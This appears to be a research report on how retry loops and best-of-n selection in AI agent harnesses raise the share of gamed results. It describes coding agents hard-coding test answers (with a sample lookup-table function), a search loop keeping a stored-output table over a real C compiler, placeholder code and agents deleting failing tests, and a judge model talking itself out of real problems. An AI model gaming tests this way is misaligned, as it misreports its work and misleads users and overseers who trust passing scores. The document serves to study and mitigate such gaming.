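# Retry loops and best-of-n selection in agent harnesses as sources of gaming without training

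## What an agent harness does and how a gamed result can come out of it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many small steps, running a command, reading the output and picking the next command until it has something to hand in. The model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to run the commands, pass the output back, stop the run and, in many systems, score the result. Engineers call that software the *harness*, or sometimes the scaffold. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the scaffold as the prompts and tool descriptions and the harness as the loop that runs them, but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for studying gaming because it includes the code that scores attempts and chooses between them.

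*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account of what can happen when something optimises a wrong score. It calls a proxy score hackable if, for some pair of behaviours, the proxy ranks one higher and the true objective ranks the other higher. The paper is mainly concerned with training, which adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that write code over several turns, still describes reward hacking as mostly a training-time issue. But a harness can also optimise against a score without changing the weights, by rerunning the agent until the tests pass or by running it five times and keeping the best result. If the tests accept some wrong solutions, gamed results may make up a far larger share of what reaches the user than of what the agent produces.

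### One task, from prompt to score

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching coding agents that game their tests, gives the agent a folder with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent may open, edit and run all of them.

Suppose the problem is to write a function that counts the primes below n, and the test file checks that it returns 4 for 10, 25 for 100 and 168 for 1000. The harness sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, typically a command line and a file editor. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to, say, open the problem statement. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model has written a first version and run the test script. If the last case fails,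 the model may edit the function and run the script again. In Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), this continues until the model calls a submit tool. A model that stops early gets a message encouraging it to go on, according to *ReAct Agent*, the manual page for the loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one run of the now old Claude 3.5 Sonnet that reached submission in 12 steps, and others that took more than 100.

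One such run, from the starting state to submission, is an *attempt*, and the record of its steps is a *trajectory*. After submission comes the *scorer*, which is whatever the harness uses to accept or rank attempts. For the primes task it is the test script. Elsewhere it may be a benchmark metric such as running speed, or a second model that grades the work. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has "trial" for attempt and "grader" for scorer, and both vocabularies are common.)

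After scoring an attempt, the simplest harnesses report it whatever the score. Others run the agent again if the attempt fails, or collect several attempts and rank them. Inspect allows one attempt by default, but has an option that lets the agent continue whenever the scorer marks its submission incorrect. The user may not be able to tell whether a pass came on the first attempt or the ninth.

### Exploits and honest passes

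An agent could also finish the primes task like this:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    return {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}[n]
```

The function passes all three tests and crashes on any other number. It is an *exploit*, an attempt that raises the score through a flaw in the scorer or the task setup instead of by doing the task. An attempt that satisfies the scorer with code that actually counts primes is an *honest pass*. Many attempts are neither, because agents also make ordinary mistakes. The instructions for a code-auditing model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) define a hack as code written to get past the tests without solving the problem for general inputs. They exclude ordinary implementations, even wrong ones.

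Studies differ in what they count as gaming. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an agent that copies expected outputs from the test file into its code, but not one that only reads the file, since the study's rules do not forbid reading. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted a hidden file with the answer in a set of text games and counted any opening of that file as a hack. Each rule suits its setup, but exploit rates measured under the two rules are not directly comparable.

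*Held-out tests*, which neither the agent nor the selection step sees, avoid some of this argument. *EvilGenie* sets aside a random 30 per cent of each problem's cases, up to ten, without telling the agent, and a held-out case for n = 50 would expose the table above. But held-out tests also catch honest work that is incomplete. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole systems against visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combine those features. One SQL database scored 100 per cent on the visible tests and 35 per cent on the hidden ones, because the agent had written a separate handler for each feature and the handlers could not share information. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", but the gap includes honest failures like this one, so it overstates the amount of deliberate exploiting.

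### Three routes to the user

A user might receive the lookup table because the agent sometimes copies the answers even when it runs once, with no loop around it. A *disposition* is a tendency, fixed in the model's weights, to produce exploits. The *per-attempt exploit rate*, p, measures it as the share of all attempts that are exploits, counted before any selection and under a stated harness. People usually have a disposition in mind when they say a model cheats, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that agents learned to cheat in training.

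The loop may instead have changed the agent's input. By the fourth try, the conversation may hold three failures and a list of the tests that still fail, and the model may then do things it rarely does from a clean start. The *context effect* is the change in p caused by what the loop adds to the model's input, with the weights fixed. Roth and colleagues measured shifts of this kind by giving five models puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, together with a mock file system that held the answer and a buggy copy of the game's code. For most of the models, the share of runs with a hack rose as the puzzles got harder. It fell, though not to zero, when the prompt forbade hacking. In a further test, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier ones. The first hack often came only after several games, and a model that had hacked once almost always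 did so again. A simple possible explanation for the repeated hacking is that once the location of the answer file is in the conversation, the model can easily open it again. Even that would be a problem for retry loops, because a loop that carries earlier attempts forward also carries forward any trick found in them.

How much the harness matters in ordinary use is less clear. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the hacking rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent after a series of automatic harness rewrites, measured on a family of tasks that played no part in choosing the rewrites. With 38 test cases, that is roughly 21 hacks against 12. AIDE, the agent at the start of the series, is itself a search loop, so selection as well as context may have contributed to the fall. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found no significant effect from moving two models from their native harnesses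 to a shared one. GPT-5.4 went from 50.9 to 58.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 71.1 to 67.0. Swapping one coding harness for another is a smaller change than a long series of rewrites, so both results can be right.

The remaining route requires no change in the agent. For example, the agent might copy the answers in one attempt out of fifty, and the harness keeps that attempt because it scored best. The *selected exploit rate*, r, is the share of tasks on which the result the harness keeps is an exploit. The *selection effect* is the difference between the exploit rate among kept results and the rate among all attempts. This effect is largest on tasks the agent cannot do honestly, because only an exploit can pass them. On those tasks, a harness that reruns the agent until an attempt passes will return either an exploit or nothing.

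Zhao and colleagues found a case where AIDE's search loop selected a gamed program over a genuine one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler inside the loop. At one point it produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. At another it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test programs and emitted their stored outputs. AIDE kept the table, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The case does not show how often Codex would write such a table in a single clean attempt, and deliberate exploits were rare across the benchmark as a whole.

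Every route to a gamed result requires that the model be able to produce the exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point about *best-of-n*, the practice of drawing n attempts and keeping the one with the highest score, which can only return something the model itself sampled. But as Wahi notes, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether the exploit turns up within the number of attempts someone is willing to run. Only the disposition route requires the model to have learned a tendency to exploit, since selection can work even when exploits are so rare that nobody running the agent once would notice.

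### Four kinds of loop

Harnesses that go beyond a single attempt come in a few designs, and they mix the context and selection effects differently.

A *fresh retry* reruns the agent from the starting state with no memory of earlier failures, so p stays the same and any gain from the loop comes from selection. The gains are large, which is why people build these loops. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Single attempts solved 67.6 per cent of tasks on average. Making five independent attempts and using the task's own tests to select a passing one raised that to 82.0 per cent. If the tests accept exploits as well as honest solutions, selection raises the rate of both.

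In a *retry with feedback*, the agent sees its earlier work or the failing test output. Wang and colleagues tried this too, giving each new attempt a summary of the last one and its test result, and at least one of five attempts passed on 87.1 per cent of tasks. Anthropic has described a more elaborate version in which an evaluator agent grades each stage of a software project against hard thresholds and sends failed work back with detailed criticism. An honest programmer would want such feedback, but the model can also learn from it which checks its work must pass, so p can change from one attempt to the next while the harness keeps selecting.

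Search loops that keep the best version use a graded score instead of pass or fail. AIDE grows a tree of program versions and builds on the most promising one. Autoresearch is simpler, refining a single line of versions and keeping track of the best so far. In these loops, an exploit that scores well partway through may become the starting point for what the agent writes next, and it can also be selected as the final result.

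The other design uses a model as the judge. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, have one model compare finished attempts in pairs, and the harness submits the winner. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, make the choice within the attempt. At every step the agent's model proposes several actions and a second model picks the one to run. They point out that ranking finished attempts cannot change what happens within them, whereas choosing an action changes the input to every later step. When a model is the judge, an exploit is anything that persuades it without doing the task. An engineer at Anthropic watched Claude, acting as evaluator, find real problems, talk itself out of them and approve the work. But a judge that reads the code may reject a lookup table that passes every test.

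### Why the route matters

Fixing the flaw in the scorer stops an exploit whether it comes from selection or from the model's disposition. But nobody finds every flaw in advance, and the other remedies depend on the source. For selection, Wahi lists caps on the number of samples, softer ranking, filters on candidates and independent evaluation, all of which are changes to the harness. A disposition calls for changes in training, such as penalties that limit how far the model's behaviour drifts and evaluation data kept out of training. A team that mistakes one source for the other may retrain a model that exploits once in a thousand attempts when it could have limited retries, or fix its own loop and then release a model that is still disposed to exploit scorers in other harnesses.

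Published figures make the diagnosis harder. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) object that leaderboards rank systems by model name and under-specify the harness, and they call for scoring harness-model pairs instead. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52.1 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8 per cent in another. An exploit rate listed under a model's name has the same defect. If it was measured on the results a loop kept, it overstates how often the model's single attempts are exploits, while a rate measured on single attempts understates how often exploits will turn up once a customer runs the model in a loop.

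The contributions of the different routes to a reported rate do not simply add up. Suppose an agent never passes a task honestly and exploits it in 2 per cent of clean attempts. If a harness's messages triple that rate to 6 per cent and the harness allows five attempts, it delivers an exploit about 27 per cent of the time. Without the reruns, the figure is 6 per cent. With the reruns but without the messages, it is about 10 per cent. Removing the reruns therefore lowers the rate by 21 points and removing the messages lowers it by 17. Together these exceed the 25-point difference between the full loop and one clean attempt, because each effect multiplies the other. A model trained down to 0.2 per cent on clean attempts would deliver an exploit about 3 per cent of the time in the same loop. The share due to selection therefore depends on what the comparison holds fixed.

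## The arithmetic of keeping one attempt out of many

Selection is the route to gaming whose effect is easiest to calculate, as long as the attempts are independent. In a loop of fresh retries, every attempt on a given task has the same probability p of being an exploit and q of being an honest pass. The scorer rejects the remaining attempts, which have probability 1 − p − q. The values of p and q, the limit n on attempts and the rule for choosing between them determine how often the user receives an exploit.

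### The rule for choosing

Suppose the harness reruns the agent until an attempt passes and gives up after n tries. It delivers an exploit on try k if the first k − 1 attempts all failed and attempt k is an exploit, which happens with probability (1 − p − q)^(k−1) × p. Adding these up from k = 1 to n gives the selected exploit rate:

r = [p / (p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^n]

The first bracket is the share of passes that are exploits, which does not depend on n. The second is the chance that at least one of n tries passes. On a single task, retrying therefore delivers more exploits only because it delivers more passes of every kind. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being an exploit (p) and a 30 per cent chance of being an honest pass (q). With up to ten tries, the harness returns an exploit 3.1 per cent of the time, an honest pass 94.4 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise.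 With either one try or ten, one pass in 31 is an exploit.

Best-of-n draws all its attempts before choosing. If exploits outscore honest work, as the lookup table in the C compiler task outscored the real compiler, then one exploit among the n attempts is enough, and

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the same agent and ten attempts, the rate is 9.6 per cent, about three times the rate under the first rule. The formula no longer includes the honest pass rate q, so being good at the task does not lower the rate.

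The difference comes from a graded score that ranks exploits above honest passes, not from drawing a whole batch. If the scorer reports only pass or fail, exploits and honest passes tie, and a harness that picks at random among the passing attempts delivers exploits at exactly the rate in the first formula. A scorer could also rank exploits below honest passes, as a model that reads the code might do. The harness then keeps an exploit only if the batch has no honest pass, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n − (1 − p − q)^n. For the same agent, that rate rises from 1 per cent at one attempt to 1.4 per cent at three, then falls to 0.4 per cent at ten, so selection with a good enough scorer can reduce exploits.

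All three formulas are the same when q = 0. If an agent cannot do the task honestly and exploits it in 1 per cent of attempts, the harness keeps an exploit in 9.6 per cent of cases with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred, whichever rule it uses.

### Retries pile up on the tasks the agent cannot do

Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the share of passes that come from exploits depends on n. Suppose that on each attempt, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing honestly on half the tasks, no chance of passing honestly on the other half, and a 1 per cent chance of exploiting any task. The harness stops at the first pass.

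| Attempts allowed | Tasks passed | Tasks passed honestly | Exploit share of all passes | Exploit share of passes on the last allowed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 25.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 45.6% | 43.3% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 49.0% | 10.5% | 92% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

The agent's behaviour on each task is the same in every row. By the tenth attempt it has passed nearly all the tasks it can solve, so almost every remaining task is one it can pass only by an exploit. A pass is probably genuine on the first try but probably an exploit on the tenth. Going from ten attempts to a hundred raises the pass rate by 27 points, practically all of it from exploits. Someone who saw only the pass rate would conclude that the extra compute had helped a great deal.

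Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same drift in real samples. They drew 200 programs per task from several models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, kept the first program that passed the original tests, and checked it against a much larger hidden test suite. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries allowed. Each sample was independent, and they attribute the rise to task difficulty. Most tasks were either easy or hard for the models. The models solved the easy ones within a few tries, which left the hard ones, where a wrong program was more likely to be accepted.

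They also fitted a model with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 58 per cent of tasks were easy, with an 87 per cent chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest were hard, with a 13 per cent chance. The original tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. On those figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16 per cent of the time, and one that passes on the third attempt, after two failures, is wrong 58 per cent of the time.

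Most of these wrong programs were not exploits in this report's sense. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only integers. The models are also old and weak by current standards. But the formula does not depend on why a bad program passes, so the drift should also appear with deliberate exploits, wherever the agent produces them at a steady rate on tasks it cannot do.

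Extra attempts can also do more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as a gain of one and an accepted wrong program as a loss of some multiple of that. With a loss of four, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free compute. In the half-and-half example above, the same loss makes it best to stop after the fourth attempt. A fifth would add some honest passes, but they would be outweighed by the exploits accepted on the impossible tasks. In general, it is best to stop when the average q of the tasks still unsolved is smaller than p times the loss.

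### How rare an exploit can be and still get through

Selecting one of n attempts cannot make any kind of result more than n times as likely, whatever scorer the harness uses. The harness can keep an exploit only if at least one of the n attempts is an exploit, and if each attempt has probability p of being one, the chance of that is at most np. If the attempts are independent, the upper bound tightens to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which best-of-n reaches when exploits always score highest.

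*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for average quality. If a scorer goes wrong only on the top fraction δ of its scores, the error can change the average quality of a best-of-n result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the full range of quality. That factor is never more than n × δ. For a flaw in the top thousandth of scores, the bound is 1 per cent of the range at n = 10, 9.5 per cent at n = 100 and 63 per cent at n = 1000. The same percentages are the chances of seeing an exploit at least once in 10, 100 and 1000 attempts if it turns up once in a thousand attempts on average.

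The ceiling also works backwards. If a harness with n attempts delivers exploits at rate r, then the per-attempt rate must be at least

p ≥ 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n)

Suppose a loop with ten attempts delivers an exploit on 54 per cent of tasks. Then at least 7.5 per cent of its single attempts must be exploits. If someone runs the same agent once per task, under the same harness messages, and finds exploits in 1 per cent of attempts, selection alone cannot be the explanation, and something in the loop must have changed the agent's behaviour. (Applying this to real cases takes some care about what counts as the same conditions, which is a matter for the section on measurement.)

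This calculation treats every task as having the same p. In practice an agent might find an exploit easily on a few tasks, because the test file is accessible there, and almost never on the rest. Selection raises the exploit rate less when p varies between tasks in this way. If p is 5 per cent on every task, ten attempts deliver an exploit 1 − 0.95^10 = 40 per cent of the time. If p instead follows a Beta(0.05, 0.95) distribution, a standard curve for a quantity between 0 and 1, the average is still 5 per cent, but about 70 per cent of tasks have an exploit rate below one in a thousand and about 4 per cent have a rate above one half. Ten attempts then deliver an exploit on only 14 per cent of tasks.

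*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance that none of n attempts on a task succeeds when the success rate varies in this way. With this particular distribution it reduces to a product:

(1 − 0.05/1) × (1 − 0.05/2) × … × (1 − 0.05/n)

The first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being an exploit. If it is clean, the second has a 2.5 per cent chance, and if that is clean too, the third has a 1.7 per cent chance. The chance keeps falling because each clean attempt is evidence that the task is one of the many where exploits are hard to find. With 100 attempts per task, at least one is an exploit on 23 per cent of tasks, against 99 per cent when every task has the same p. The same paper's measure of similarity, the correlation between two attempts on one task, is 0.5 here and zero in that uniform case.

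*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why gains from repeated attempts often come slowly. On any one task, the chance that all n attempts fail shrinks exponentially with n. Averaged over a benchmark, that chance shrinks more slowly, as a power of n, if and only if enough tasks have success rates very close to zero. The result concerns honest success, but it applies to any event that an attempt can produce.

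Tasks in real agent benchmarks seem to vary widely in difficulty. Wang and colleagues measured a single-attempt pass rate of 67.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench. If every task had been equally hard, five attempts per task would have solved 99.6 per cent of them, but they solved 82.0 per cent. Pass rates do not directly show that exploit rates vary as much, but it would be odd if exploit rates did not vary at all.

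The inversion still gives a minimum for the average p when p varies between tasks. For a given average p, that variation can only lower r, so a loop that delivers 54 per cent in ten attempts needs an average p of at least 7.5 per cent. This minimum can fail if the harness deliberately makes the attempts differ, for instance by assigning each a different approach. Then we know only that r is at most n times p, and the minimum drops to 5.4 per cent.

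Inequality thus has two opposing effects. Differences in q shift retries towards impossible tasks and raise the exploit share of passes, while differences in p concentrate the exploits on a few tasks and lower the share of tasks where an exploit gets through. A benchmark's averages do not show how strong either effect is, so predicting r requires several attempts on each task.

### Why KL divergence is a loose guide to exploits

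Much of the theory of best-of-n uses a different measure of how far selection can move a model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's new distribution of outputs and its old one. This is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Researchers plot quality against KL divergence to compare selection with training, since a small divergence suggests that most of the model's original behaviour is intact.

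For best-of-n there is a neat formula. Give every output a rank u, the share of single attempts that score no higher. A single attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density, taken over best-of-n results, is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.40 for ten attempts and 3.62 for a hundred, using natural logarithms.

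Several earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so unlikely that the n samples rarely include the same one twice. Otherwise it can be far too large. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most raise the better output's probability from 50 per cent to 100 per cent, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the harness draws more samples.

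The KL bound is a poor guide to how much best-of-n can amplify a rare exploit, even where the bound is accurate. Best-of-ten can produce a KL divergence of at most 1.40. If that whole change went into one behaviour, it would be enough to raise an exploit from 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, but the n-fold ceiling limits best-of-ten to 9.6 per cent. Training has no such ceiling, because an update to the weights can make one behaviour many times likelier and leave everything else nearly unchanged. A trained model could therefore have amplified a rare exploit much further than a best-of-n loop with the same KL divergence.

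Wahi uses the KL bound to limit how much selection can widen the gap between score and real quality. For errors that span a range of one, the limit at ten attempts is 0.84, which rules out very little when quality runs from 0 to 1.

### When extra attempts make the result worse

The discussion so far has been about how often an exploit gets through, but most researchers have studied a slightly different question, whether average quality falls as n grows. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write many solutions to each school mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, pick one. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions and then declined, which they attributed to the search finding solutions that fooled the verifier. A year later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect systematically. They used one reward model (a model trained to score answers) in place of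 the true judgement and trained weaker ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, by best-of-n or by training, the true score rose and then fell.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally defined reward hacking through selection. Their definition applies to methods with a parameter, such as n, that raises both the average score and the divergence from the original model as it increases. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a setting above which average true quality is always lower than at that setting, even though the average score keeps rising. They call the highest such setting the hacking threshold.

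The running example has a hacking threshold of ten attempts. Under best-of-n that ranks exploits above honest passes, the harness delivers an honest pass when at least one attempt passes honestly and none is an exploit, which has probability (1 − p)^n − (1 − p − q)^n. With p = 1 per cent and q = 30 per cent, this is 30 per cent for one attempt, peaks at 88 per cent for ten and falls to 37 per cent for a hundred. If the harness instead stops at the first pass, its share of honest results rises steadily towards 97 per cent as more attempts are allowed. This doesn't count as hacking under the definition, which considers only average quality, even though the harness delivers three times as many exploits as a single attempt.

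Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the curve of true quality against n. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking". The shape depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the score at each end of the score range. Rise-then-fall needs a scorer that is informative about poor work and misleading about the work it scores highest, such as a test suite with a loophole.

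Their theorem rules out any other shape for every bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose that, when attempts are sorted by score, the bottom half are worth 0, the next 40 per cent are worth 0.9, the next 9.9 per cent are worth 0 and the top 0.1 per cent are worth 1. The average quality of the kept attempt then rises to 0.55 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at about n = 44 and rises again towards 1, so the curve changes direction twice. The proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove a safer statement, that the curve changes direction no more often than true quality does as score rank increases. The four shapes are therefore the only possible ones when quality changes direction at most once. An agent whose exploits score between two grades of honest work could produce a more complicated curve.

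Wahi gives a small example that can be checked by hand. A model has five possible outputs, a to e. The scorer ranks them alphabetically, with e highest, but the best output is c. The chance that best-of-n keeps a given output is the probability that all n attempts score no higher than it, minus the probability that all n score lower.

| Output | True quality | Score | Kept at n = 1 | Kept at n = 10 | Kept at n = 100 | Kept at n = 1000 |
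|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 30% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
| c | 0.9 | 0.80 | 16% | 55.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| d | 0.4 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 28.6% | 58.9% | 0.7% |
| e | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| **Average true quality** | | | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The average score rises from 0.30 to 0.81, 0.95 and 1.00, so a dashboard with only the score would show steady improvement, but true quality peaks at 0.68 at n = 8. Output e appears once in 200 attempts. Selection can raise its frequency at most n-fold, so it is kept less than 5 per cent of the time at n = 10, but almost always at n = 1000. Most of the early damage comes from d, a more common output that the scorer misjudges less seriously.

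Which output the scorer misjudges matters as much as the size of the error. Wahi also tries a scorer that overrates output a, the worthless one that makes up half of all attempts. With that scorer, two attempts lower average quality from 0.31 to 0.18, and ten lower it to below 0.001. An evaluator would notice this error quickly because it shows up in ordinary samples, but an error like the one on output e can pass any check that looks at a few dozen attempts.

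Accuracy can fall when a learned reward model chooses among too many answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer questions from three reasoning benchmarks and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

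Gui and colleagues found much less trouble. They reanalysed public data with 32 answers per question, covering 65 combinations of 13 learned reward models and five tasks. Answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. On that benchmark, one reward model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 points of accuracy by 32. Three others did worse than a random pick with as few as two candidates, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The two studies are compatible, since Yu and colleagues searched 512 candidates rather than 32 and chose a setting known to go wrong. Still, the failures Gui and colleagues found were all in code, which makes them relevant to coding agents.

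Gui and colleagues also ask what kind of scoring error makes the curve bend. If the score is true quality plus independent random noise, and extreme noise is as rare as under a normal distribution, more samples never hurt. If extreme errors are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, a very high score eventually stops being evidence of quality, and the chosen answer becomes no better than a random one. When the noise is largest on the worst answers, selection can do worse than random even if the noise is normal. An exploit resembles this last case because the scorer's largest error, giving full marks for no work, occurs on worthless attempts.

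### Softer selection and its limits

Soft best-of-n makes selection depend less on the highest score. It draws n attempts as before but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every attempt has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose ten attempts include one exploit that scores 1.0 and nine honest ones that score 0.9. Ordinary best-of-n always keeps the exploit. With λ = 10 the exploit is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as any single honest attempt, so the harness keeps it 23 per cent of the time.

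Soft selection sometimes picks the worse attempt even when the scorer is right. With the same λ, it chooses a bad attempt that scores 0.7 over a good one that scores 0.9 in 12 per cent of cases. If exploits score highest, any rule that favours higher scores picks them at least as often as a random choice would, so soft selection can lower r towards p but not below it.

Khalaf and colleagues tune λ, or n, with a procedure called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of attempts with their scores and true quality, converts the scores to ranks, and solves for the setting at which a small increase would not change average true quality. In one test they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made higher scores mean lower true quality among the top-scoring ones. When this affected only the top 5 per cent, tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true quality than best-of-n from around 50 samples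 upwards. They also trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences, after deliberately mislabelling a quarter of those preferences. Soft selection then reached peak quality without the decline that followed under best-of-n. When the score was always at odds with quality, HedgeTune correctly chose λ = 0, which ignores the score.

Outside language models the results are weaker. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tried soft selection among 75 candidate actions for robot-control models and found that it helped modestly. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error. On the six bad programming combinations, Gui and colleagues compared soft selection with a plain cap on n, which they chose on half the data and tested on the other half. Each method recovered about 9.2 points of accuracy relative to best-of-32.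 The cap is simpler and saves compute.

Another approach, from Yu and colleagues, changes the score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers and subtract a penalty when the prediction is poor, expecting the reward model to be least reliable on unusual answers. With 512 samples, this raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 1.7 to 11.0 per cent on BigBench-Hard. The penalty alone, without the reward model, reached 22.1 per cent on BigBench-Hard, which reflects how poor the reward model was on that benchmark more than the strength of the method. A hard-coded answer table might well look unusual next to ordinary attempts, but an exploit that the agent often produces would not.

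Theoretical work gives reasons to limit n, but not to abandon best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that performance declines when n is large, that a well-chosen n is optimal only under strict conditions, and that a more pessimistic sampling rule avoids the decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that these conditions look strict because the earlier analysis judged scorers by the size of their errors, whereas best-of-n uses only their ranking of the attempts. When scorers are judged by ranking, best-of-n with a tuned n can be optimal. Both papers identify a danger at large n.

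This tuning maximises average quality and is not designed to keep exploits out. In the running example the best setting is ten attempts, at which the harness still delivers an exploit 9.6 per cent of the time. An owner who minds exploits more than failures has to build that into the measure of quality, as Stroebl and colleagues did with their loss for wrong programs. Tuning also needs true quality labels, which for a coding agent would mean held-out tests, and it can only account for exploits that appear in the calibration sample. If an exploit occurs once in a thousand attempts, a calibration sample of 32 attempts on a task will miss it 97 per cent of the time, while a search over a thousand attempts on that task would produce it at least once 63 per cent of the time.

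## Retry loops that feed failures back to the agent

Fresh retries affect what the user receives only through the harness's choice of which attempt to return. A retry with feedback also shows the agent what went wrong, so its exploit rate can change from one attempt to the next.

### What the agent gets back

Suppose the agent in the primes task submits a function that looks for divisors only up to 30. It correctly returns 4 for 10 and 25 for 100, but it counts 961, which is 31 × 31, as a prime and so returns 169 for 1000. The harness runs the tests, adds the failing test's output (something like "expected 168, got 169") to the conversation and calls the model again. The model can look for the number that the function wrongly counted as prime, or it can add a line that returns 168 whenever n is 1000. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent runs out of tries.

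The error message from a failed test contains the value that the test checks for, so an agent can hard-code the answer after one failure without ever opening the test file. A harness that hides its tests but returns their full output therefore reveals part of their contents.

Most research harnesses keep every earlier try in the same conversation. The *Ralph* loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, keeps only the files. Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives its simplest form as one line of shell script:

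```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The Ralph loop repeatedly starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same prompt. In each run, the agent begins with an empty conversation, picks one item from a plan file, writes the code and runs the tests for that part. If they pass, it updates the plan and commits the change. In the next run, it can learn about earlier failures only from what they left in the files, such as half-finished code and notes on how to build the project. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) dates Huntley's post to July 2025 and an official Anthropic plugin to that December. The plugin uses a hook that fires when the agent tries to stop. Dex objected that it missed the point of the technique, which was to split the work into small pieces with independent contexts.

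Huntley used the loop to build a programming language, and his account is anecdotal evidence from one project. He found that Claude tended to write minimal or placeholder code, which he attributed to training that rewards code for compiling. He added a warning in capital letters to the prompt, and when Claude ignored it, he ran more loops to find the placeholders and list them as work to do. The agent also writes many of the tests in such a project, so a later run can delete a test that fails. Huntley therefore has each run write down why a test exists, so that a later run with no memory of writing it can judge whether to delete the test, change it or fix the code.

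### The exploit rate at the k-th try

To describe a loop whose agent changes as it goes, we need a rate for each try. The *exploit rate at the k-th try*, p_k, is the share of exploits among k-th attempts, counting only tasks on which the first k − 1 attempts failed. If s_k is the share of tasks still open after k attempts, a harness that stops at the first pass delivers exploits at the rate

r = p_1 + s_1 × p_2 + s_2 × p_3 + … + s_(n−1) × p_n

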